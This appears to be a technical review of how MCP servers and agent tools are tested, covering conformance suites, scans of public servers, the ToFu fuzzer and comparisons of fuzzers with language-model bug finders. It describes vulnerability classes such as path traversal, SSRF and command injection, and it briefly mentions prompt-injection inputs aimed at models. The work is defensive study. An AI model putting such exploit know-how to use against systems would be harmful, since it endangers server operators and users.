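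The MCP project's own conformance suite had missed all 32. Both kits passed its 42 applicable checks and the required checks in a suite from Yaw Labs. These suites mainly send valid messages to a running server and check that it responds properly. If a suite's client uses the same kit as the server, the client can also block malformed messages before sending them. Sun and colleagues avoided this by writing a client that did not depend on any kit.

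They used that client on 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields of the handshake. The servers did better with malformed addresses in requests to read a resource. Of the 21 that supported such requests, 15 rejected the address, five looked for the resource and one accepted the request. Some programmers had evidently added the check that the kit lacked.

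The researchers finished their experiments on 10 July, before the project released kits for the current protocol version, so only a new run can show which gaps remain. A project rule should help with future changes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* (SEPs are proposals to change the protocol), a change in observable behaviour becomes final only once the official test suite covers it. Each mandatory or recommended requirement must either map to a check or have a documented reason for having none.

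The Model Context Protocol's published pass rates cover only applicable required tests, leaving out those that are pending, skipped, experimental or under dispute. A kit can therefore score 100% while some requirements remain untested.

### Servers on the public internet

Padilla tested servers in use instead of kits. In July 2026 he gathered addresses from eleven public sources, confirmed 640 MCP servers and tested 414 of them with a program called Corvus. Thirteen of its 34 test modules examine only what a server publishes about itself, and the other 21 send the server requests. The study found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

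Only some of these modules send malformed messages. Others send well-formed calls whose arguments come from fixed lists of values known to cause trouble in badly written software. The two kinds of test produced different results:

| Test | Servers flagged | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed messages | 52 | Medium |
| Missing or weak schema checks | 31 | Medium |
| Fixed inputs: commands or database queries hidden in arguments | 38 | Critical |
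| Fixed inputs: making the server open an address it should not | 29 | Critical |
| Fixed inputs: manipulated resource addresses | 24 | High |
| Fixed inputs: text aimed at a language model | 22 | High |

The three vulnerabilities that Padilla describes in detail were all found with fixed inputs. A document-search tool passed its argument straight into a database query, a web-fetching tool accepted any address, and a third tool copied the user's text into a model's instructions. The protocol does not prohibit any of these arguments, so the faults lay in the tools' code.

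The result for malformed messages is hard to interpret. Padilla first defines a failure as an error reply that leaks internal details, but later describes the flagged servers as accepting malformed messages without an error. The total of 52 doesn't distinguish between these two faults.

In Padilla's study, 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account. Some of these servers used other credentials, such as fixed tokens, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the one scan for which Padilla gives a count, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credentials. The sample also overrepresents servers without OAuth, because he excluded any that answered the first contact with an authentication error.

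The number of flagged servers is a poor estimate of the number of real faults. Excluding authentication, the counts in Padilla's full table add up to 275, while 68 vulnerabilities passed his manual review. Some servers probably run the same faulty package, and other flags may be false alarms. Padilla has not yet measured how often the modules are wrong.

Padilla did the manual review alone and acknowledges that this could introduce confirmation bias. When the paper appeared, 49 of the 68 advisories were under embargo, so outsiders could examine only the other 19. Repeating the tests on the same servers would also be difficult, because 41.6% of those confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. However, Padilla has published Corvus, so other researchers can run it on a new sample. For now, the study provides good evidence that serious faults exist on public servers but only weak evidence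 of how common they are.

### What a pass supports

If the invoice server returns the required error for every malformed request in a test, that is evidence that its message handling enforces the rules the test covered. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reader needs to know the protocol version, which requirements the test checked and whether the test client could send invalid messages. If the server uses an official kit, much of the result should carry over to other servers on the same version of that kit, because they share the code.

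If the tests covered argument types, a pass also means the programmer of `save_attachment` can expect `folder` to arrive as a string. But the protocol has no rules about which folders the tool may write to or which emails the user wants sent, so a pass doesn't settle either question.

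## Fuzzing the code behind each tool

In July 2025 the MCP project fixed two faults in Filesystem, its reference server for reading and writing files. The server should work only inside folders the user has allowed. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a link inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a fault in how the server compared folder names, which could let it accept a forbidden path that began with the same characters as an allowed one. Neither fault involves a crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss both. GitLab credits Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, with reporting the issues.

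### The oracle problem for tools

This difficulty is usually called the oracle problem, the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input (Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*). A formal specification solves it where one exists, as one largely does for MCP messages. Otherwise, testers can derive a standard from sources such as the documentation or an earlier version of the program, or look for behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. If none of these is enough, a person has to judge each result, which is impractical for thousands of generated calls.

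Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts a faulty run, and complete if it never rejects a correct one. For Filesystem, the crash rule is nearly complete, because a correct call should hardly ever crash the server. It is far from sound, because it accepts every forbidden read that ends normally. Fuzzers use the rule anyway because it needs no specification and suits long runs, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes.

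Google has extended its OSS-Fuzz service to detect flaws other than crashes. *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes SystemSan, a detector that monitors a running program and reports when an input could make it execute an attacker's commands. SystemSan found a serious command-execution flaw in TinyGLTF, an open-source library, and an outside contributor later added a detector for access to arbitrary files. Such detectors work well for behaviour that is almost always wrong. Many tool calls are harder to judge because the same action, such as opening a given file, may be the purpose of one tool but violate the contract of another.

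Tool descriptions can partly supply the missing standard. They exist to help a model decide when to call a tool, but a sentence such as "saves a file in the user's document folder" also states a limit that a tester can check. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and found that 11.3% had no description. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the remaining descriptions with the code, using one prompt to check for agreement, another to check for disagreement, and a third to resolve conflicts between the two answers.

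This method found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%). Most commonly, the description promised functions the code lacked. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as sending data to an outside server. The true number of mismatched tools is probably higher. When the researchers hand-checked 200 tools that the method had passed, they found mismatches in five. At that rate, the method would have missed nearly 400 tools overall. A description is therefore a usable but fallible standard for most tools.

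### From a description to a test

ToFu, Ananto and colleagues' fuzzer, turns tool descriptions into oracles using 74 prepared checks. Most of the checks are linked to an entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each check specifies which arguments it applies to, which kinds of hostile value to try, what rule a safe tool should obey and what evidence is needed to detect a violation. The path check, for example, applies to arguments that name a file or folder, and its rule is that the tool must stay inside a permitted folder.

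To test `save_attachment`, ToFu would first extract the tool's name, description and schema. It would send these, with a one-line summary of each check, to the language model GPT-4.1, which would select the checks that apply. Because `folder` and `message_id` are both strings, only the names and descriptions show that `folder` is a place on a disk and needs the path check. In the experiments, the model selected three checks per tool on average, and none for 193 tools. Those tools still get some testing, because 11 checks run on every call and 35 more run whenever relevant evidence appears. Another 27 run only if the model selects them, and one is never used.

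The model also writes about 11 starting inputs for each tool by adapting values from a prepared bank to the tool's arguments. For tools that take documents, it can call helper programs that create valid files, which it did for 119 tools. Google's Atheris, a coverage-guided fuzzing engine, then varies the arguments without further input from the model, mostly keeping the calls valid under the schema.

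An ordinary program checks the calls, and the evidence available to it depends on the server's programming language. Inside a Python server, ToFu can record sensitive operations such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network address. For the path check, it follows any links from each file the tool opened to the real location and tests whether that location is inside the permitted folder. The permitted folder depends on the installation, so the tester has to specify it in a configuration file.

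ToFu has no such recorders for JavaScript, the language of the Filesystem package, so there it relies mostly on the tool's arguments and reported results. It records a violation if an argument breaks a check's rule and the tool still reports success. This is weaker evidence, because a tool might report success without doing anything dangerous. The path version of this check also runs only on arguments with names like "path", "file" or "dir", so it could miss a path argument with an unusual name.

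One of the candidates shows that a tool's description and output can be enough to reveal a flaw. A JavaScript tool was described as taking a screenshot of a webpage, but its code checked only that the argument was a well-formed URL. ToFu supplied a URL that pointed to a file on the server's disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file's contents. The schema allowed the URL and nothing crashed, so the call was a violation only because the description specified a webpage.

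GPT-4.1 never receives the result of a run, so it cannot dismiss a real failure or report a false one. But it does influence the verdict in advance. For each outside check it selects, it also specifies whether the tool should reject a bad value, may return a harmless substitute such as an empty list, or should accept the value as part of its job. If the model wrongly chooses the last option, that check will never report a failure for the tool, however long the fuzzer runs.

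Limiting the model to this role avoids some known problems. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models as oracles. In 44 of them, researchers observed the model asserting behaviour that the program did not have. In 38, some oracles were too weak to catch faults they should have caught, and in 11, some were so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

### What ToFu found

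Ananto and colleagues started from a public collection of 13,875 MCP server records. They removed duplicates, archived projects and projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, and kept Python and JavaScript code. This left 1,404 projects with at least one tool. They could install 482 and list their tools, execute a tool call in 417, and get at least one successful result from 273.

Those 273 servers list 3,405 tools, but ToFu executed only about 1,500 in each full run. Its main result is that 343 tools contained a bug, which is 10% of the listed tools but about 23% of the number that ran.

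ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. To check them, the researchers reproduced the behaviour, read the code and considered what each server was for, so that a tool meant to run scripts would not be counted as vulnerable for running them. They rejected 103 candidates as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers. About four in five candidates were therefore genuine, counting duplicates. The researchers were judging the results of their own fuzzer, and some of their judgements depend on how they interpreted a tool's purpose.

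| Class | What the server does | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns part of the caller's text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Path traversal | Reads or writes files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | Writes the caller's line breaks into a log, which allows forged entries | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Connects to an address it should refuse, such as one on a private network | 7 |
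| Data exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents out | 5 |
| Command injection | Passes the caller's text to the operating system as a command | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | Leaves a file behind after the call | 1 |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs, or 68%. Both can be harmless in practice. Reflected output is most dangerous when a browser displays it, and most tools that echo, store or format text return some of it unchanged. The researchers' rules class log injection as low impact if the log contains only debugging messages. The 79 bugs that involve path traversal, SSRF, exfiltration or command injection are more relevant to file theft and machine hijacking.

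A small number of bugs can still include a serious one. On one WordPress server, all 13 candidate reports were duplicates of a single SSRF bug. SSRF also matters well beyond hobby projects. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, based on information from security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, that Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate, the French government's DINUM and an Indonesian city had all fixed the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers.

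The evidence behind the candidates also varied. For 326 of the 508, ToFu had directly detected a dangerous operation or unsafe text in the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that a tool had reported success for an argument it should have refused. Path-traversal candidates depended heavily on this indirect evidence. In one full run, the outside check determined the class of all 100 path-traversal candidates. A team that ran ToFu without the manual review would therefore have a much less reliable list.

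### What the model and the starting inputs contribute

To measure what each part of ToFu adds, the researchers removed one part at a time and ran the rest on the same 273 servers, for 60 seconds per tool. Unless noted, the figures count candidates that nobody had reviewed by hand. The full version averaged 430 candidates, fewer than the 508 in the main result, which combined several campaigns.

| Version of ToFu | All candidates | Path traversal | SSRF | Reflected output |
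|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, average of three runs | 430 | 101 | 41 | 197 |
| Starting inputs written by a fixed program | 396 | 91 | 43 | 194 |
| No selection of checks by the model | 311 | 0 | 4 | 237 |
| No model at all | 293 | 0 | 0 | 233 |
| No starting inputs | 244 | 1 | 42 | 122 |

Without the model, ToFu still produced about two thirds of its candidates, but four fifths of these were reflected output, and none were path traversal, SSRF or command injection. The checks for these more dangerous classes depend on knowing what an argument means, which the fixed program could not work out.

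The model's starting inputs mattered much less than its selection of checks. A fixed program that filled the schema with values from the prepared bank came within 8% of the full total of candidates. With no starting inputs, ToFu lost 43% of the candidates and executed about 250 fewer tools. A team that cannot send its code to a language model could therefore keep most of ToFu's reach by choosing the checks by hand and generating the starting inputs from the schema.

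Running all 74 checks on every tool did not slow the fuzzer down, but it more than doubled the number of reports. The researchers labelled all the reports by hand, and over 90% of those for tools that only this version had flagged were false. Running every check also exposed 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five were SSRF bugs in a JavaScript server, for which the model had selected a check that works only in Python. Telling the model which language the server uses should prevent that mistake.

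The recorders inside Python servers also helped. Without them, the number of candidates from Python servers fell from 169 to 107, while the JavaScript total barely changed.

Three runs of the full version gave similar totals of 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. Any two runs had between 75% and 81% of their combined candidates in common. If a bug doesn't reappear after a repair, the repair may have worked or the fuzzer may have missed the bug, so the tester should replay the exact call that first exposed it. The three runs also reused the same stored answers from the model, so fresh answers could add further variation.

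ToFu found 231 of the 253 reviewed bugs within 60 seconds of starting on a tool, and the other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. Ananto and colleagues conclude that running time does not limit the fuzzer. Their data only partly support this, because only 34 of the 273 servers had a longer, 24-hour run, and all 22 late bugs came from those servers. On those 34, about a fifth of the reproducible bugs appeared after the first minute. Longer runs on the other 239 servers would probably have found more bugs.

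At a typical speed of about 45 calls a second, ToFu can call each tool about 2,700 times in a minute. The rule of three does not apply to these calls, because a coverage-guided search chooses them. A minute without failures is better evidence that the tool lacks the bugs ToFu usually finds quickly than of any particular failure rate.

### Other methods on the same servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other programs on the 273 servers. CodeQL searches source code for known kinds of weakness without running it. Cisco's MCP Scanner applies text rules to tool descriptions and asks a language model about the descriptions and code. ToolFuzz has a model write user requests and looks for cases where an agent fails to use the tool properly. VIPER-MCP traces how arguments flow through code, then has an agent try to exploit what it finds. The fifth and simplest program had Claude Sonnet 5 review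 each tool once and give a verdict.

| Method | What a flag means | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Contract violation that passed manual review | 118 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model judged a tool vulnerable | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | The code matches a known weakness | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | An agent's call failed or gave a wrong answer | 92 | 56 | 40 |
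| VIPER-MCP | An argument can reach a dangerous operation | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | A description or the code looks suspicious | 46 | 23 | 20 |

The last column helps in interpreting the overlaps. If ToFu and Sonnet 5 had flagged servers independently, the overlap would have been about 118 × 119 / 273 ≈ 51 servers. The actual overlap was 71, which is more than chance but well short of close agreement. Some of the excess may arise because servers with many tools give every method more opportunities to flag something. For Cisco's scanner, the overlap is hardly above chance.

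Two methods can also flag the same server for unrelated reasons. On a server for searching academic papers, CodeQL, ToolFuzz and Sonnet 5 all pointed to the same path traversal as ToFu. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu none. Many of CodeQL's alerts there and on similar servers concerned general coding practice, such as logging variables with sensitive names, and did not show that a hostile argument could do harm. Cisco's text rules alone accounted for 29 of its 46 flagged servers. These rules respond to words that suggest a powerful tool, such as one that sends email, even if the tool checks its arguments properly.

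Some disagreements arise from different definitions of a bug. VIPER-MCP confirmed four exploits on servers where ToFu reported nothing, and all four were in tools designed to run code or commands supplied by the caller. ToFu treats a tool as correct if it does what its description says. An organisation deciding whether to install such a tool may reasonably care more about the danger than about whether the tool matches its description, and it would get no warning from a clean ToFu report.

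The counts were also not checked equally. ToFu flagged 147 servers, of which 118 remained after manual review. Ananto and colleagues examined selected cases from the other programs but report no systematic check of those programs' findings. They did not check ToolFuzz's reports of wrong answers, about 46% of which are false according to its developers. The totals of 118 for ToFu and 119 for Sonnet 5 therefore don't show that the two performed equally well. Sonnet 5 flagged 48 servers that ToFu did not, and those reports could be real bugs that ToFu could not reach, false alarms or a mix of both.

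Other studies give reason to be cautious about unchecked findings. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server projects and judged only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified to be exploitable. That figure can't be applied directly to Sonnet 5, because a fault can be real without being exploitable and the two reviews used different methods. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners together labelled 96.89% of servers risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often gave conflicting results.

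The comparison does show that ToFu can find bugs the other programs miss. It confirmed bugs on 47 servers that Sonnet 5 had passed, and on eight that none of the other five programs had flagged. One of the 47 had a command injection, which is among the most serious classes of bug. ToFu also made few language model requests, with two per tool before fuzzing began, plus occasional retries. On the same servers, ToolFuzz made 21,614 requests and VIPER-MCP made 39,982.

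### Code the fuzzer could not reach

ToFu did not flag 88 servers that at least one of the other programs did. In about 63% of these cases, ToFu never reached the code that does the tool's main work, because the server failed to start, hung, or rejected every call over a missing password or an identifier in the wrong format. On a server for the website system Sitecore, ToFu executed all 123 tools, but only one returned success because the rest failed at login. Sonnet 5 flagged seven of those tools from the source code alone. ToFu would have needed a working Sitecore installation behind the server to confirm or refute these reports.

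A clean result from a server like this provides almost no information about its code. To test `save_attachment`, a tester would need a mailbox containing real messages with attachments. Otherwise, every generated call would stop when the tool looks for the message, and the code that writes to disk would never run. A useful report therefore gives both the number of calls sent to each tool and the number that succeeded. Running time can't replace these counts, because a fuzzer that fails to log in tests only the login code, even if it runs for a week.

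Getting unfamiliar software to run is part of the problem, and AI agents can do some of that work. Chen and colleagues used a group of agents to install servers, diagnose failures and repair them, producing a collection with more than 37,288 servers that can be tested while running. They confirmed that these servers respond to real protocol messages, but not that every tool can be called successfully. Many tools would still need an account with an outside service.

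Fuzzing a server can damage the test machine and the accounts supplied for the test. During ToFu's runs, four servers affected the test machine: one deleted files outside its workspace, one followed a path outside its permitted folder, one closed terminal sessions that belonged to other programs, and one started new processes without limit. The researchers ran their fuzzers inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the machine. A sandbox does not protect remote data such as a mailbox, so a fuzzer that logs in to real services should use disposable accounts with nothing valuable in them.

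Some faults produce no visible sign in a single run, even when the code is reachable. Ananto and colleagues found such faults in about a fifth of the servers that only the static programs had flagged. They include settings that let too many websites contact a server, filters that fail to remove everything they should, and races, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. The researchers consider static analysis better suited to finding these faults. Coverage can also be misleading when a tool is a thin wrapper around a larger program. A browser tool may contain a few dozen lines that the fuzzer covers within seconds, while nearly all the work happens inside the browser, where ToFu does not measure coverage.

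ToFu also tests each call separately, so it can miss faults that depend on earlier calls. Suppose the mail server lets an agent create a folder, rename it and then save an attachment there. If the server checks permissions only when it creates the folder, the fault appears only after the rename, so a fuzzer must make all three calls in that order to expose it. RESTler solved a similar problem for web services by passing identifiers from one reply into the next request, and Ananto and colleagues propose the same for tools but have not built it. The need has grown since the July 2026 version of MCP moved some state into identifiers that tools take as arguments. A fuzzer that invents those identifiers will nearly always get an error and leave the code behind them untested.

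## What fuzzers and language models each find in ordinary software

Researchers have been testing agent tools with fuzzers and language models for only a year or two. Both methods have a longer record on ordinary software such as browsers, databases and video decoders, where maintainers can confirm what testers report.

### The OSS-Fuzz record

Google launched its free OSS-Fuzz service in 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that it has found tens of thousands of bugs. *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*, a second-hand summary, reports over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs by May 2025.

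These reports are unusually reliable because OSS-Fuzz uses sanitizers, checks that a compiler builds into a program to catch errors as they happen. AddressSanitizer, for example, reports when a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Each report also includes an input that triggers the failure, so a maintainer can reproduce it. Kilian and Ingram describe the false positive rate as near zero.

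OSS-Fuzz can only test code reached by a harness, a short program that someone has to write to pass generated inputs to one part of the software. Google later gave some of this work to a language model. According to SC Media, by late 2024 the improved harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and had exposed 26 bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reported that one of them had been in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites, for two decades. The fuzzer found these bugs, but only after the model's work on the harnesses allowed it to reach the code.

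### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

In 2024 a language model agent called Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a heavily fuzzed database engine, without relying on a fuzzer. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers, built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. The team reported the error in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. According to SecurityWeek, the faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release.

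Fuzzers had missed the bug partly because the existing harness could not reach the SQLite extension involved, according to TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats*. Google's researchers corrected the configuration and fuzzed for another 150 CPU-hours, but still did not find it.

That much computing equals about six processors running for a day, which is very little by OSS-Fuzz's standards. The experiment shows that the bug was hard for a fuzzer to find, but a longer run might have found it. Big Sleep also had an advantage because it was looking for a vulnerability similar to a known one.

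### Mythos Preview and the FFmpeg bug

Eighteen months later, Anthropic reported a much larger search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked it to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, identified a possible bug and ran the program to check it. It then either reported a bug, with an input that demonstrated it, or concluded that there was none. The researchers started each run from a different file so that the model would not keep finding the same bugs.

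One of the bugs was in FFmpeg, a video encoding and decoding library that many researchers have fuzzed. Its decoder for the common H.264 format divides each frame into slices and numbers them, but it stores the numbers in a field that is too small for very large counts. This causes trouble only if a single frame contains tens of thousands of slices, and ordinary videos use only a handful. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because it would be hard to exploit.

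Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that automated testing tools had hit this flaw five million times without catching it. This is probably because a frame with 50,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with 500, so coverage doesn't indicate whether a fuzzer is getting closer. Someone who had read the code could still build the rare input on purpose, as with the secret `folder` string.

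Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about 1,000 already-fuzzed projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity tiers, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of two earlier models. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of these crashes had different causes, so the total is not a count of new bugs. Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program on ten fully patched targets.

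The model depended on the same oracle as a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because AddressSanitizer can separate real ones from a model's mistakes. All 112 bugs they had reported to Firefox using an earlier model were genuine. A reported fault that causes no crash would be much harder to confirm automatically.

People still have to review and fix the vulnerabilities a model finds. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%.

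### The AI Cyber Challenge

Accounts of successful searches leave out the bugs that a model missed and a fuzzer would have caught. The AI Cyber Challenge allows a fairer comparison, because the organisers knew where most of the bugs were. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had about 143 hours to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

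The scored tasks contained 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written and planted in real C and Java projects. After the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how many of these bugs fuzzing could find without a language model. They ran ordinary fuzzers on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness, three times, and compared the results with the teams' results.

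| Result | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing alone found the bug | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fuzzing missed it, but at least one team found it | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither fuzzing nor any team found it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All known vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |

Fuzzing alone found three quarters of the C bugs but only about a sixth of the Java bugs. Zhang and colleagues say this is partly because the Java programs expected inputs with more complicated structure, such as XML, and had poorer default starting inputs. Many of the Java bugs also made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

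The 22 bugs in the second row are the best evidence of what language models added. Fifteen of them were in tasks where the system received a recent code change and had to find the bug in it. Models could read the change and work out an input that would trigger the bug. They also handled formats such as spreadsheets, and conditions that random changes to an input rarely satisfy, such as a value that must still be dangerous after decompression.

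Zhang and colleagues did not rerun each system with its model removed, so they infer the models' contribution from the systems' designs. The inference is reasonable because three teams had added little to basic fuzzing except language models, and all three found several bugs that fuzzing alone had missed. However, fuzzing alone might have found some of the 22 bugs with a longer run or better starting inputs.

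Of the seven bugs that nobody found, some required several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models made mistakes in those steps. Others lay behind a simpler bug that made the program hang. The fuzzer kept triggering the hang and never got past it.

The teams also missed bugs that plain fuzzing could find, mostly because of engineering problems. One project's compiled files took up about a terabyte and probably crashed some systems. One bug appeared only when the same input ran a second time, so systems that checked each input once discarded a valid result. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

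The teams that relied most on models did not score highest for demonstrating bugs. Team Atlanta, which combined many fuzzing and model-based methods, scored highest with 79.6 points. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on this measure with 70.1. It built its search around conventional fuzzing and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. Theori (2025) had a complete pipeline for demonstrating bugs without fuzzing and scored 54.3, but its system largely stopped scoring partway through the final, so this total probably understates how well its method works.

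Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) says that Theori used fuzzing as a fallback, starting from inputs that its agents had tried without success. FuzzingBrain came fourth, and its website, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, credits model-based strategies with nearly all the bugs the team demonstrated. The team's 2025 paper of the same title says that they used only one conventional fuzzer and probably missed bugs as a result.

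Besides the planted bugs, the seven systems found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities in ten projects. All these results come from models available in mid-2025. Mythos Preview's results suggest that the same systems would do better with current models, while plain fuzzing would perform the same.

### Searching with agents in 2026

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) presents AFuzz, a system that starts from reports of old bugs instead of a fuzzer's usual starting inputs. One agent works out why an old bug happened, and others look for places where the same mistake could occur. The agents then write and run test programs to check each suspicion. The method is closer to human code review than to fuzzing, because the agents decide what to try and run relatively few tests.

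Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. It reported 40 bugs, three of which were duplicates. Guided by the same past V8 bugs, it reported another 19 in the engines of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate. Google paid $35,000 in rewards for four of the V8 vulnerabilities.

One of these bugs shows how the search differs from mutation. Big Sleep had found that one of V8's compilers stored a count in a field that was too small. AFuzz found the same mistake in another of V8's compilers, where a WebAssembly program could trigger it instead of a JavaScript one. A fuzzer that mutated the original JavaScript would have been very unlikely to produce the necessary WebAssembly. Like the FFmpeg bug, this one appears only when an input contains tens of thousands of the same element, and fuzzers that make small changes to small inputs seldom create such an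 input.

The method is expensive, so Park and Yun processed only about 750 of their 3,146 old bugs. It also needs a public history of bugs, which many programs lack. A simpler version with a single agent performed about as well as their four-stage design, so much of the result may come from the underlying model.

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both language models and fuzzers. Agents read one function at a time, describe suspicious code and check each other's descriptions. Another agent then tries to write an input that causes a crash, with support from fuzzers. The system counts a vulnerability only if the input makes a sanitizer report the same crash every time.

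This approach found 36 of the 40 C vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, compared with 30 for plain fuzzing in Zhang and colleagues' test. The budgets differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the agents added. The new bugs it found are better evidence, because descriptions of them cannot have been in a model's training data. The paper reports 41 new bugs in 19 projects in its introduction but 29 in 12 in its abstract, so it is unclear how many the maintainers have confirmed.

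*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, tested three Claude models on 77 programs, each with a known bug. The models could read the code and submit inputs, but could not fuzz the test program directly. Any reproducible crash counted as a success, even if it came from a different bug. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, crashed 60 programs. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 crashed four of the other 17, and no model crashed the remaining 13. A model's failure to find a bug in one attempt is therefore weak evidence that a program has none.

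### Dividing the work between model and fuzzer

If fuzzers fail because coverage gives them too little guidance, a language model could supply more. An existing technique, IJON, lets a programmer add notes to the source code that mark which internal values represent progress. In a maze game, for example, a note about the player's position makes the fuzzer keep inputs that reach new squares, even when they run no new code. These notes take expert time to write, so *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them.

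The models' notes were about as good as human ones but did not improve fuzzing overall. On Magma, a standard collection of real bugs, the notes helped the fuzzer trigger 16 bugs sooner but slowed it on 18. Human experts' notes gave similarly mixed results, so the models' understanding of the code was not the main problem.

The notes often steered the fuzzer to the wrong place. In one case, the fuzzer reached the faulty code 4 million times before triggering the bug. By the end of the 24-hour run, it had reached that code almost 64 million times, although there was nothing more to find there. Marking only one bug at a time did not reliably help. So a model can correctly identify suspicious code and still make a fuzzer slower.

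A different division of labour worked better for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *SyzHarness*, by Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), tries to recreate a bug from the published patch that fixed it. This usually requires a series of kernel calls in the right order, with particular values in some of them. A language model reads the patch and the surrounding code, then writes the sequence of calls, leaving the uncertain values open. Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer, searches for values that trigger the bug. If the calls don't reach the faulty code, the model revises the sequence.

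Li and colleagues recreated 78 of 100 bugs from a Google reward programme, in an average of 2.9 hours each. They also recreated 73% of the bugs in an older benchmark and 40 of 50 recent ones. One bug shows why the model needed a fuzzer's help. The repair showed that a certain length had to be below a limit to trigger the crash, and a model working alone chose a value just under that limit. This produced an ordinary error message, because only one value in the forbidden range caused the crash. A fuzzer can find such a value by trying thousands a minute.

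All these bugs were already known, and the model could use the repair to work out where to look. SyzHarness is therefore evidence that this division of labour works when someone already has a suspected bug to test. It does not show how well the combination would find bugs in unfamiliar code.

*Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) tested whether a model could make coverage guidance unnecessary. A coding agent wrote programs that generated valid, varied inputs for seven Java libraries. On four of the seven, these generators covered significantly more code than generators written by people. Adding coverage guidance helped the human-written generators, but in most cases it improved the agent's by less than 3%, which was not statistically significant. The experiment measured coverage rather than bugs found, and a test can run faulty code many times without exposing the fault, as the FFmpeg case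 shows.

### Is model auditing displacing fuzzing?

Qiu (2026) argues in *OverrideFuzz* that language models weaken the economic case for grammar-based fuzzing. Fuzzing became popular because computer time was cheap and expert reviewers were expensive. But a model can read an interpreter's source code and work out the same unusual cases that a grammar fuzzer produces, without anyone building a generator. Qiu expects that as models improve, there will be less reason to spend machine time on grammar fuzzing.

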